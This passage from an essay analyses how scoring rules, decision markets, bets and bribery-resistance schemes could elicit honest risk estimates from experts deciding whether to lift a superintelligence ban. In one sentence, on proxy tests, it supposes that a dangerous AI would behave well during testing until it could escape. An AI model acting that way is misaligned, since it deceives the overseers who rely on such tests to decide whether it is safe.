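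An anonymous expert panel would run the same risk, because a campaigner could report 0% without having to defend it. The way judges are selected may offer the more useful lesson. If AI companies and campaign groups each nominated some of the experts, both would have reason to choose people whose answers they could predict.

### Drug advisers with ties to one company

Members of US drug advisory committees resemble AI researchers more than judges or bankers do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks these committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. It usually follows their advice but doesn't have to. Some members have received money from drug companies, for instance as consultants.

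Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined the votes and declared financial interests of 1,379 committee members. Members with financial ties to only one firm seemed to vote in its favour, according to the summary in The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study. Members with ties to several firms showed no such bias.

One explanation is that ties to competing companies can offset each other. A consultant to both the maker of a drug and its competitor gains little from either result. This would not apply to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would restrict all the leading AI companies. If a researcher consulted for five of them, each tie would give her a reason to want the ban lifted. Her incentives would resemble those of an adviser with one client, though she might look more independent.

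The votes do not prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company may hire experts who already think well of its drug and would vote for it without payment. Later evidence is also less clear. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as expertise predicted votes better than financial ties did.

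Cooper and Riskind also studied the committees after Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts of interest. The average expertise on the committees dropped sharply, and votes for approval went up, which nobody had intended. A rule that kept company researchers off a superintelligence panel could also reduce the panel's expertise, since many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

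Exclusion can also miss less obvious ties. FDA committees include one representative of patients and one of consumers, and many of these representatives are active in advocacy organisations. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examine how many of these organisations take money from the industry. The FDA has paid less attention to this conflict than to those of scientists. Members of an AI panel could have a similar conflict if they are active in safety institutes or campaign groups that depend on a few donors.

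### Climate scientists and unwelcome findings

In the cases so far, people had a stake in a particular vote or number. Climate scientists face less direct consequences, because the public, journalists and campaigners may use anything they publish. In 2016, the communication researcher Senja Post published a survey of 123 climate scientists in Germany. Most of them thought the public should hear more clearly about the uncertainties of climate change, but they did not actively raise these uncertainties with journalists. They also feared that people would misinterpret their results or that interest groups would exploit them.

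Post then showed each scientist one of two versions of an invented research finding and asked how willing they would be to publish it. One version implied that climate change would be fast, the other that it would be slow. Worries about public use weighed more heavily against the slow version. Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference between the groups reflects the direction of the finding rather than differences between the scientists.

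The scientists may not treat a real result the way they said they would treat an imaginary one, and holding back a finding is different from stating a false one. A scientist might think it dishonest to misreport a probability but responsible to wait for more data before publishing something that opponents will misuse.

This kind of caution could affect a panel on superintelligence even if every expert answered truthfully, because experts form their beliefs partly from what their colleagues publish. While a ban is in force, safety researchers might hesitate to publish encouraging results for fear of helping to lift it, and company researchers might hesitate to publish alarming ones. If so, the panel would report honest beliefs based on skewed evidence. Paying experts for honest answers or choosing between the mean and the median would not correct this.

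### Stakes, visibility and later checks

The table compares the cases with a survey that decides a ban.

| Case | Individual's stake | Who could see individual answers | Later check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-stub vote | $10 or a stub | The researchers | None, since it stated a preference |
| Tree-planting votes | Up to C$75 | The researchers | None, since they stated preferences |
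| Libor | Trading profits and the bank's reputation | Everyone | Partial, against actual borrowing |
| Freeski judging | National loyalty and career | Everyone, with trimmed scores marked | Immediate, against other judges |
| Figure skating after the reform | National loyalty, career and traded favours | Marks public, but without the judges' names | Immediate, but only for the panel as a whole |
| Drug committees | Income from companies | The FDA and the public | Over years, as patients take an approved drug |
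| German climate scientists | Public use of their findings | Readers of their research | Over decades |
| Ban on superintelligence | Income, career and possibly survival | The government's choice | Possibly never |

The expert panel has the largest stakes of any case in the table, and its factual answers are the least likely to be checked. Its members would not necessarily lie more than traders did, since scientists may care more about accuracy. But the cases give little reason to think that expertise alone prevents misreporting when much depends on the answer, since banks misreported their own borrowing costs even though they knew them better than anyone.

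Visibility had different effects in different cases. Freeski judges seem to have become less partial when everyone could see which scores the calculation had thrown out, and skating judges did not become less partial when their names were removed from their marks. Yet publicity also gave Barclays a reason to understate its borrowing costs during the crisis. The difference is probably whether the audience could recognise an accurate answer. Other judges and spectators had watched the same run and could tell a fair score from a biased one, so accuracy protected a judge's reputation, whereas investors could not see a bank's true borrowing costs, so a bank protected its reputation by looking healthy. An expert who publishes a probability for superintelligence faces an audience more like the investors, because her colleagues, employer and allies know whether they like her number but cannot tell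 whether she believes it.

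## Why scoring rules fail on questions that never resolve

An employer can pay a weather forecaster for accuracy because everyone knows within a day whether it rained. A government could pay its panel of experts the same way if it later found out whether superintelligence stayed under control. Payment formulas that reward honesty go back at least to 1950. But they need a question that *resolves*, meaning that its true answer becomes known, and the question behind a ban may never resolve.

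### How payments can reward an honest probability

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula, based on the report and the later outcome, whose expected value is highest for an honest report. The standard example comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write the report *r* as a fraction, so that 80% is 0.8, and let the outcome *o* be 1 if superintelligence stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. The expert receives

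1 − (*r* − *o*)²,

perhaps in thousands of dollars. A report of 80% earns 0.96 if control holds and 0.36 if it fails.

If the expert's belief is *p*, her average payment is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *r*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Her report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers the payment otherwise. So an honest report earns more than any other, whatever she believes. If she believes the probability is 80%, she earns 0.84 on average by reporting 80%, 0.83 by reporting 90% and 0.80 by reporting 100%.

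The proof assumes that she wants the highest average payment, has no stake in the decision and can collect the money whatever happens.

### What the government would get to see

If the ban stays, nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe. There is then no outcome to score the forecasts against, and experts who said 95% and 10% can both go on believing they were right.

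If the government lifts the ban and catastrophe follows, the answer is clear, but the experts and the people who would pay them may be dead. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course.

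If the government lifts the ban and nothing bad happens for years, the question is still open, because control could fail later. Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that a few quiet years would settle little. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median answers were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Someone who held all three views should still put the risk for the rest of the century at about 9% if no such catastrophe had happened by 2030, and at about 5% if none had happened by 2050.

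Only a loss of control that people noticed and survived would resolve the question cleanly.

### Payments that only survivors can collect

Suppose the government lifts the ban and promises to pay by Brier's rule, but everyone knows that losing control would kill the experts. An expert then collects only if control holds, so her average payment is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²].

An expert's average payment is highest when she reports a 100% chance of survival, whatever she believes, as long as she sees any chance of it. If she believes the chance is 10%, she earns 0.019 on average by reporting 10% and 0.1 by reporting 100%. Experts who cared only about the money would therefore all report that superintelligence is safe, even if they were terrified of it.

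Less extreme versions of the problem also distort reports. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) explains that a proper scoring rule generally stops being proper if a payment is worth more to the expert after one outcome than after another. Suppose an expert believes there is an 80% chance that no loss of control will occur. If a dollar is worth half as much to her after a loss of control, her best report is 89%. If it is worth a tenth as much, her best report is 98%.

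For smaller disasters, the bias can run the other way. Hoga and Lehmann describe earlier research on the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public pays most attention to forecasts after a crisis, such as the 2008 financial crisis, and so gives the most credit to people who always predict calamity. An expert who hopes for such credit would overstate the danger of a disaster that leaves people alive to give it.

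### Payments that depend on the decision

Scoring rules also fail if the government keeps the ban, because there is then nothing to inspect and the experts earn nothing. This would be true even if everyone survived the lifting of the ban and an infallible inspector could settle the question soon afterward.

Suppose the decision depends on the median, and the other hundred reports are split evenly around the 90% line. The last expert believes 80%. If he reports 80%, the ban stays and he gets nothing, but if he reports 90%, the government lifts the ban and he earns 0.83 on average. The payment meant to make him honest is his only reason to lie, since he has no opinion about the ban and no shares in an AI company.

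Economists found this problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose between actions by having experts forecast the results of each. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and experts earn money by improving them. Suppose an expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's should be 70%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she pretends that B is incompetent and pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, and she profits from her correct forecast about A.

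Paying experts for accuracy also gives them a reason to favour actions with predictable results. Under Brier's rule, an honest expert who is certain of the result expects to earn 1, while one who thinks two results are equally likely expects to earn 0.75. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses a similar rule to show how this can lead an adviser to misrepresent the better action so that the decision-maker picks a more predictable one.

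### Why a lottery would repair the payments

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts in a decision market that always picks the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues solved this problem by having the decision-maker take every available action with some positive probability and divide each payment by the probability of the action taken.

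For the ban, the government could follow the panel figure 99% of the time and do the opposite 1% of the time. If the pivotal expert honestly reports 80%, the government lifts the ban with a probability of only 1%, but then pays him a hundred times the usual amount. On average he earns

0.01 × (0.84 / 0.01) = 0.84.

If he reports 90%, he earns 0.99 × (0.83 / 0.99) = 0.83 on average. The probabilities cancel, so he can no longer gain by changing the decision, and he again earns the most by reporting honestly.

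Chen and colleagues also prove that strict incentives for honesty are impossible without such a lottery. If the government would never take a particular action, forecasts about that action could never affect anyone's pay.

The lottery is expensive. If the basic payment is up to $1,000, a 1% chance of lifting the ban means promising each expert up to $100,000, or $10.1 million for the whole panel. If the government cuts the chance to one in a million, the promise rises to $1 billion per expert, and it grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

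For a ban on superintelligence, the risk from the lottery is a more serious objection than the money. Suppose the honest panel figure is 60%, so the experts see a 40% chance of losing control. A 1% chance of lifting the ban anyway creates a 0.4% chance of losing control. If losing control killed all eight billion people, the lottery would kill 32 million people on average, solely to keep 101 experts honest. A manager who occasionally hires the second-best developer can live with the result, but a government could not reverse a loss of control.

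Experts would also have to believe that the government would follow the draw. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule, but they must trust that every action can be chosen. Few experts would expect a government to follow a draw that required it to permit a technology its own panel considered unsafe. Even if it did, the experts would again be paid only if they survived.

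*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York et al., 2021) describes a mechanism that may avoid the need for a lottery. People report simultaneously, without knowing what the others will say. Under certain conditions, their uncertainty about the decision serves the same purpose as the lottery, so the decision-maker can follow a fixed rule. A survey could easily keep its answers sealed until the end, and the government would not have to lift the ban at random. However, the payments would still depend on an outcome that nobody may ever observe.

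### Giving experts a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, instead assume that the decision-maker always follows the expert's recommendation. They prove that the expert's payment must then work like a share in the decision-maker's project, rising in value when the project goes well.

A share in the ban decision could pay an expert $90 if the ban stays, $100 if the government lifts it and control holds, and nothing if control fails. If she thinks control has an 80% chance of holding, she expects $80 from lifting the ban, so she recommends keeping it. At 95%, she expects $95 and recommends lifting it. She switches at 90%, the same threshold the government uses. The share also works if nobody is left to pay her after a catastrophe, because it pays nothing in that case.

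In return, the government learns much less. An expert who puts the probability at 85% and one who puts it at 10% both recommend keeping the ban and both collect $90. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this is unavoidable. Beyond the recommendation, such a payment can reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action. If it rewarded accuracy about anything else, the expert would be tempted to recommend whichever action was easiest to predict. So the government gets something close to a vote, though one that reflects its own tolerance for risk instead of the expert's.

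Similar rules apply when there are several experts. No expert may hold a position that gains value when the project fails, so pessimists could not be paid for being right.

The $100 payment is also hard to schedule. If the government pays it after ten quiet years, the expert only has to judge whether those ten years will be quiet. She may also prefer $90 now to $100 in ten years, so the government would have to add interest. Above all, a share this small works only if the expert cares about nothing but the payment. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, point out that earlier work on decision scoring rules leaves out experts who care about the decision itself.

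### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even if the government decided to lift the ban, the panel's figure could affect how safe the result was. Companies might take fewer precautions if the figure was reassuring and more if it was alarming.

Suppose the government consults a single expert, and the true probability of control is 95% minus a fifth of whatever she reports. A report of 79% would be accurate, since 95 minus a fifth of 79 is about 79. But under Brier's rule she scores slightly better by reporting 75%, which frightens the companies into raising the true probability to 80%. Her report is then a little less accurate, but the outcome is more predictable, which improves her expected score.

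This side effect could also be harmful. If the formula started from 30% instead of 95%, she would gain by sounding too reassuring, because the companies would relax, making control even less likely and the outcome again easier to predict.

Hudson proposes removing this kind of incentive by making experts compete. With two experts, the government could pay each one her own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains from bringing it about. Hudson proves that with two or more experts, a zero-sum rule can, without a lottery, lead the decision-maker to the action it would prefer if it knew what the experts know. For this to work, the decision-maker must judge each action by the most favourable forecast any expert gives.

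On a safety panel, that would mean lifting the ban based on the most optimistic expert's answer. The competition is supposed to keep that expert honest, since a rival can profit from his mistake. But if control fails and nobody survives, the rival never collects, so an expert who reports a 100% chance that control will succeed can't lose.

### Bets paid in advance

People who disagree about extinction can bet on it by having the optimist pay first, so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. In 2026 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250. If the world has not ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2026) says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the terms are the same as in his 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

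If money in 2030 is worth as much to Colburn as money now, he should accept only if he thinks the chance of the world ending is above 50%. Accepting therefore seems to reveal something about his belief. But the bet also works like a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments on the 2017 bet (Econlib 2017). Doubling the money in less than four years means paying at least about 19% interest a year above inflation. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either, so someone who can borrow at 10% would get a better deal from the bank and should turn the bet down even if certain that the world will end.

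Caplan draws the opposite lesson. He argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to. But pessimists may find it hard to borrow this way. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which concerns a similar bet of €10,000, a participant says he can borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Another commenter questions the value of receiving the money now if twice as much has to be locked up as security. Without security, though, the optimist has to trust someone who expects never to repay.

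Prepayment can in theory even produce a proper scoring rule. Suppose the government pays each expert 1 − *r*² now, and the expert repays 2 × (1 − *r*) on an agreed date if humanity is still there. If *p* is the expert's probability of that, the average gain is

1 − *r*² − 2*p*(1 − *r*) = (1 − *p*)² − (*r* − *p*)²,

which is again highest for an honest report. In thousands of dollars, an expert who believes 80% receives $360 now and owes $400 later. Nobody needs to collect anything after a catastrophe.

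Reports under this rule depend heavily on how patient experts are. An expert who believes 80% but values a dollar due in ten years at 60 cents today does best by reporting 48%. Prepayment therefore lowers the reports of impatient experts, whereas payment on survival raises every report to 100%. Experts can also still gain by misreporting to change the decision. If the government cancels the deal when the ban stays, a pivotal expert who believes 80% gains $30 on average by reporting 90% and getting the ban lifted, and nothing by reporting honestly.

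A deal of this kind also measures survival, which is not quite the same as control, and it does not distinguish between futures in which money loses its value. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that a person may reasonably stop saving because she expects either extinction or a utopia in which savings have no meaning. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* mentions another of Hanson's ideas, trading tickets to disaster shelters. The ticket price would show how much people feared the disaster. But tickets are worth buying only if the shelter would work, and a shelter may offer little protection from a superintelligence.

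### Scoring experts on questions that do resolve

The most practical substitute is to ask about something that will be known soon. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that questions that resolve quickly are often of doubtful relevance, and that the most relevant ones may take decades. They suggest asking about clusters of early-warning signs, each linked to the long-run risk in its own way. They also suggest having forecasters predict one another's answers. The XPT tournament did this because nobody could score its long-run forecasts in time, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

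The Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts some questions that resolve sooner, such as how much cybercrime loss the FBI will report in 2026, 2028 and 2031. It also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models were already out, so the question stayed open.

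The timing of payment can distort answers too. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident before a deadline, including a 20% chance that it happens in the first year. If the government pays as soon as an accident happens, and she values early money 25% more than money at the deadline, she does best by reporting 33%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this bias in data from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Existing forecasts of such events therefore probably overstate the chance that they will happen early. Paying everyone on the same fixed date should remove the financial part of this incentive.

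Honest answers to proxy questions don't guarantee an honest answer to the main one. An expert can build an excellent forecasting record on cybercrime and then report 0% on superintelligence to protect the ban. To prevent this, the government would have to infer her belief about superintelligence from her proxy answer.

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) propose that the decision-maker ask experts to forecast a piece of evidence she holds, then pay them by a proper scoring rule once she reveals it. The evidence must be checkable and related to the real outcome. Because the payment does not depend on her decision, she does not need to decide by lottery.

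A government could, for example, secretly test a proposed method of control while the ban is still in force. Suppose everyone agrees that a method that will work passes the test two thirds of the time, and one that will fail passes it one third of the time, the same odds that Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. An expert who believes 80% then expects a pass with a probability of

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60%.

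The government multiplies her forecast by three, subtracts one, and gets back 80%. It has the test result before it decides, and everyone is still alive to be paid.

The weak point is the agreement about what the test shows, because no one has records of past superintelligences from which to calculate how often a dangerous one would pass. Suppose an expert thinks the test is worthless because a dangerous system would behave well until it had the chance to escape, and so pass just as often as a safe one. If she honestly forecasts a pass with a probability of two thirds, the government reads her answer as 100% confidence in control. The experts who worry most about deception would therefore appear to be the most confident in control.

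The experts must also be unable to influence the result used to score them. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), which studies paid advice in general, argues that an adviser's report may influence the decision but must not influence the result that determines her pay. Many people qualified to sit on the panel also design and grade safety tests. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's limited interest in the decision, but they can't fix the problem of influence over the grading, because they raise the reward for tampering as much as the reward for honesty.

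Even a perfect test would give the experts only a weak reason to be honest. An expert who wants the government to read her belief as 90% instead of 80% only has to raise her forecast of the test from 60% to about 63%. If the basic payment is $1,000, the exaggeration costs her about $1 on average, compared with $10 if the government could score the belief directly.

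## How large payments must be to outweigh a stake in the decision

Suppose the government could score the experts' beliefs directly, because everyone would eventually learn whether superintelligence would have stayed under control, whether or not the government bans it. Suppose also that the experts would be alive to collect their money. Each expert would still weigh a payment for accuracy against what they stand to gain or lose from the decision.

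### The best report for an expert with a stake

The arithmetic is simplest without a threshold. Let the chance that the government lifts the ban equal the mean of *n* reports, so that a mean of 70% gives a 70% chance. An expert with belief *q* gains *c* dollars if the government lifts the ban, and Brier's rule pays her up to *b* dollars for accuracy. Leaving out terms that don't depend on her report *r*, she expects to gain

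*c* × *r* / *n* − *b* × (*r* − *q*)².

The first term is the value to her of making the lifting of the ban more likely, and the second is the payment she gives up by departing from her belief. The slope of this expression is *c*/*n* − 2*b*(*r* − *q*), which is zero at her best report,

*r* = *q* + *c* / (2*bn*).

If the result is below 0 or above 1, she reports the nearest end of the scale.

With 100 experts and a stake of $1 million, an expert who believes 40% and would gain from lifting the ban reports 100% if she is not paid. A payment of up to $10,000 reduces her exaggeration to 50 points, so she reports 90%. A payment of up to $100,000 reduces it to 5 points, so she reports 45%. If she would instead lose from lifting the ban, she reports 0% without payment.

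At $100,000, she gains only $250 from the remaining exaggeration. Five extra points in her report raise the chance of lifting the ban by a twentieth of a point, which is worth $500 to her, but reduce her payment for accuracy by $250. If she would give up $250 to avoid making a false statement about her own field, she reports honestly. The payment therefore doesn't have to outweigh the stake by itself, because a dislike of lying can also discourage exaggeration.

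The formula assumes that she cares only about her average gain. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that Brier's rule, also called the quadratic rule, is not proper for people who dislike risk. They tend to report probabilities closer to 50%, which makes the payment depend less on the outcome.

### Why no budget removes all exaggeration

Raising *b* shrinks the shift but never eliminates it. Under the $100,000 rule, exaggerating by one point gains the expert $100 and costs her $10, while exaggerating by a tenth of a point gains her $10 and costs her ten cents. The gain is proportional to the exaggeration and the cost to its square, so a small enough exaggeration always gains her more than it costs.

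Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no other payment formula avoids this. In their model, each adviser uses private evidence to form a belief about a future event, then reports a probability. The government wants its decision to be a particular function of the advisers' true beliefs, but it sees only their reports. It chooses a rule for turning reports into a decision, and a proper scoring rule for paying the advisers from a fixed total budget. Each adviser also gains or loses in proportion to the decision. The government does not have to know these stakes, or even what kind of evidence the advisers have.

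If the intended decision depends on beliefs at all, no finite budget can guarantee that the actual decision will match it. For small stakes, there are always some beliefs and stakes for which the two differ by at least roughly

(1/16) × (total stakes / budget) × sensitivity.

Sensitivity measures how strongly the intended decision responds to advisers' beliefs. If the beliefs of *k* advisers change one after another, each by at most *δ*, the decision may move at each step. Λ is the largest possible sum of these movements. Sensitivity is the highest value of Λ² / (*δ* × *k* × log 3*k*) over all choices of *k* and *δ*.

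Wüthrich and colleagues also construct a payment scheme that comes close to this limit for a family of gradual decision rules. It concentrates the reward for accuracy on the part of the scale where a report can affect the decision. Suppose a government consults one adviser. It keeps the ban if she reports 85% or less and lifts it if she reports 95% or more, and the chance of lifting it rises evenly in between. Under the scheme, a small misreport between 85% and 95% costs her eleven times as much as the same misreport elsewhere on the scale.

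On a large panel, this advantage mostly disappears. If the decision depends on the mean, any report can change it, depending on what the other experts report, and the scheme becomes an ordinary quadratic rule again. A government could restore some of the advantage by limiting each expert's influence. For example, it could count every report below 80% as 80%, while still letting an expert who believes 30% report 30%.

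"Close to the limit" refers to how manipulation grows with stakes and shrinks with the budget; the actual numbers can be far apart. For 100 experts with stakes of $1 million each and a total budget of $10 million, the theorems imply that every mechanism can miss the intended chance of lifting the ban by at least 0.04 percentage points, and that the special scheme misses it by at most 60 percentage points. The plain Brier rule above misses it by 5 percentage points if all the stakes point the same way. The theorems are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for setting a budget.

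Wüthrich and colleagues suggest that recruiting more advisers can reduce manipulation without raising total payments, although smaller individual payments may discourage effort. This works if the total of all stakes stays fixed. It doesn't help if every new expert brings a stake of $1 million, because each expert's best report depends on the total budget, *b* × *n*, and not on how many experts share it. With a budget of $10 million, each expert would exaggerate by 5 points whether the panel had ten members or a thousand.

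The practical evidence for the scheme comes from a computer simulation of lending, based on a study in Uganda in which villagers estimated whether their neighbours would repay small loans. In the main version, the lender made slightly less profit with ten advisers per loan than by lending to everybody, but about twice as much with a thousand. The Ugandan study did not use the payment scheme, so nobody yet knows how real advisers would respond to it.

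### What a sharp threshold does

A 90% threshold makes the problem much worse, because a tiny change in the panel figure can reverse the decision. Suppose a pivotal expert believes 89.9% and the government pays up to $1 million for accuracy. Reporting 90% costs her $1, so a stake in the decision worth more than $1 is enough to make her misreport.

Wüthrich and colleagues' lower bound shows that money cannot solve this problem if the intended decision jumps from keeping the ban to lifting it. For some beliefs, the actual chance of lifting the ban will be wrong by at least one sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points, however small the stakes and however large the budget.

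Uncertainty about the other reports softens the threshold only slightly for each expert. If the median of a 101-member panel decides, and every other expert is equally likely to report above or below 90%, a given expert has about an 8% chance of being pivotal. Crossing 90% is then worth $80,000 to her if she has a $1 million stake. To deter her from exaggerating by more than five points, the government would have to offer her up to $32 million, or about $3.2 billion for the whole panel. Without a threshold, $10 million was enough to do the same.

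*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) suggests that misreports may do little harm. A misreport matters only if it changes the decision, and experts are most tempted to misreport near the threshold, where the government is almost indifferent between its options. For example, lifting the ban when the true probability is 89.9% is hardly worse than lifting it at 90%. But an error of five percentage points isn't small when the possible harm is extinction.

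The government could replace the jump with a slope, for example by having the chance of lifting rise from 0 to 100% as the panel's mean rises from 85% to 95%. This slope is ten times as steep as it would be if the chance of lifting equaled the mean. Each expert therefore exaggerates ten times as much, and each point of exaggeration moves the chance ten times as far, so the distortion is a hundred times as large. Keeping the chance within 5 points of the intended one would take a budget of $1 billion instead of $10 million. The government would also have to decide by lottery whenever the mean fell between 85% and 95%, which is hard to defend for a choice it may be unable to reverse.

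Keeping the threshold secret can smooth its effect without a lottery. If experts know only that it lies somewhere between 80% and 100%, then from their perspective the chance of crossing it rises gradually across that range, even though the government follows a fixed rule. Boutilier notes that hiding the policy reduces the incentive to misreport without removing it. A secret threshold would also be awkward to write into a law that the public is supposed to trust.

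### Shares, careers and survival

Shares are the easiest stake to value. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of its stock when it went public in November 2026, or roughly $44 million each. The average overstates the typical stake, partly because early employees hold far more than the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) also shows that the figure counts each option at the full share price, without subtracting what the employee must pay to exercise it.

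Only part of that value would depend on a ban, since the company also sells existing products. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as making recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) the core of the business plan. If lifting a ban raised the share price by 10%, the average employee would gain $4.4 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, so most of them could not quickly sell their whole stake.

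Experts may also have their careers at stake. Anthropic's staff costs exceed $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Someone who expected to work there for two more years if the ban ended would have up to $2.4 million at stake, though not all of that cost reaches the employee. A safety researcher who would lose a $200,000-a-year job for five years if the ban ended has a stake of $1 million in the other direction.

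An expert may also fear for her life. Anthropic itself warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. If she thinks lifting the ban creates a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI and she dies, and she values her life at $10 million, lifting it costs her $1 million on average. At 40%, it costs her $4 million. The most worried experts would therefore exaggerate the most, making the field look more divided than it is.

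The table shows the payments that would limit the exaggeration to five points. It applies the formula to a panel of 100, with the chance of lifting equal to the mean.

| Stake | Size | Maximum payment per expert | Maximum for 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that gain 10% | $4.4 million | $440,000 | $44 million |
| Two years in a company post | $2.4 million | $240,000 | $24 million |
| Own life, at a 10% risk | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
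| Everyone's lives at $1 each, at a 10% risk | $800 million | $80 million | $8 billion |

The last row is the most troubling, because an expert who would pay just one dollar to save a stranger's life has a far larger stake than any shareholding could create. An expert who expects superintelligence to cure fatal diseases could have an equally large stake in lifting the ban. Payments can plausibly outweigh financial and career interests, but not sincere concern for humanity, and the government would hardly want experts who lack that concern.

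If the government knows an expert's stake in the decision, it can cancel the stake instead of paying enough to outweigh it. Boutilier proves that an expert reports honestly if her payment equals a proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. An engineer with $1 million at stake would pay back $1 million if the government lifted the ban. She might refuse to take part, so the government could instead pay her an extra $1 million if the ban stayed, which gives her the same incentives. If the government's estimate of her stake is wrong by $200,000, she behaves like someone with a stake of $200,000 and exaggerates by one point under the $100,000 rule.

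That could work for shareholdings, which are recorded, but not for moral concern. The government would have to ask experts how much they cared, and they would have reason to misstate that too.

### Bribes from outside

Bribes are easier to counteract than stakes that experts already have. Wüthrich and colleagues consider an outsider who promises advisers a payment proportional to the decision. The outsider has to pay on the whole decision, including the part that would have happened anyway, but profits only from the change the bribe causes. A large enough budget can therefore make every such bribe unprofitable, so a rational briber offers nothing and the advisers report honestly.

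In one example, a city will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood barriers, depending on how likely its advisers think a severe storm is. A construction company earns 5% of whatever the city spends. With a single adviser, the city would need a payment budget of $100 million to be sure of preventing bribes. With 20 advisers, it would need $5 million, and with 100, $1 million.

For the ban, suppose a company would gain $150 billion if the government lifted it, a tenth of the value at which Anthropic went public. Suppose also that the chance of lifting equals the mean of 100 experts' reports, and that their honest reports would all be 90%. Promising an expert one dollar if the ban is lifted then costs the company 90 cents on average. The promise isn't worth making if the government pays each expert more than about $8.3 million for accuracy, or $833 million in total. If the honest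 reports would be 10%, the same promise costs only 10 cents, so the government needs nine times the budget to deter it.

The required budget grows without limit as the chance that honest answers would lead to the ban being lifted approaches zero. The guarantee therefore covers only decision rules under which the chance of lifting the ban never falls to zero and changes gradually with experts' beliefs. A government that always kept the ban when the survey result was below 90% would meet neither condition.

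The result also depends on whether the company can see individual answers, because if it can, it can pay an expert to give a particular one. Under the $8.3 million rule, an expert who believes 85% loses $187,500 by reporting 100%, while the extra 15 points are worth $225 million to the company. Sealed answers would make such a deal hard to enforce because the company couldn't check what the expert reported. The skating union hid its judges' names for the same reason.

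### Detecting a misreport with a choice between lotteries

A government might try to identify false reports instead of preventing them. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) proposes a test for people who value money differently depending on the outcome. One example is the expert who believes 80% but does best by reporting 89% because a dollar is worth half as much to her after a loss of control.

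The test has two steps. The expert first reports a probability, and a scoring rule turns her report and the outcome into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Because the payment is a chance of winning instead of dollars, her attitude to risk doesn't matter. She then chooses between two coin tosses that combine the prize with an action known to make control more likely, such as funding an extra team of safety inspectors. The first toss gives both the prize and the inspectors on heads and neither on tails. The second gives only the prize on heads and only the inspectors on tails.

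Suppose the inspectors would raise her probability of control from 80% to 85%. If a dollar counts as 1 when control holds and 0.5 when it fails, each dollar of the prize is worth 0.925 to her with the inspectors and 0.9 without them. She therefore prefers the toss that pairs the prize with the inspectors, and Tsakas proves that this choice shows she reported a number above her belief. Someone who prefers the other toss has reported too low a number, and someone who is indifferent has reported honestly. The inspectors arrive with a 50% chance either way, so her wish for safety doesn't affect the choice. The government also doesn't need to know how much the inspectors help.

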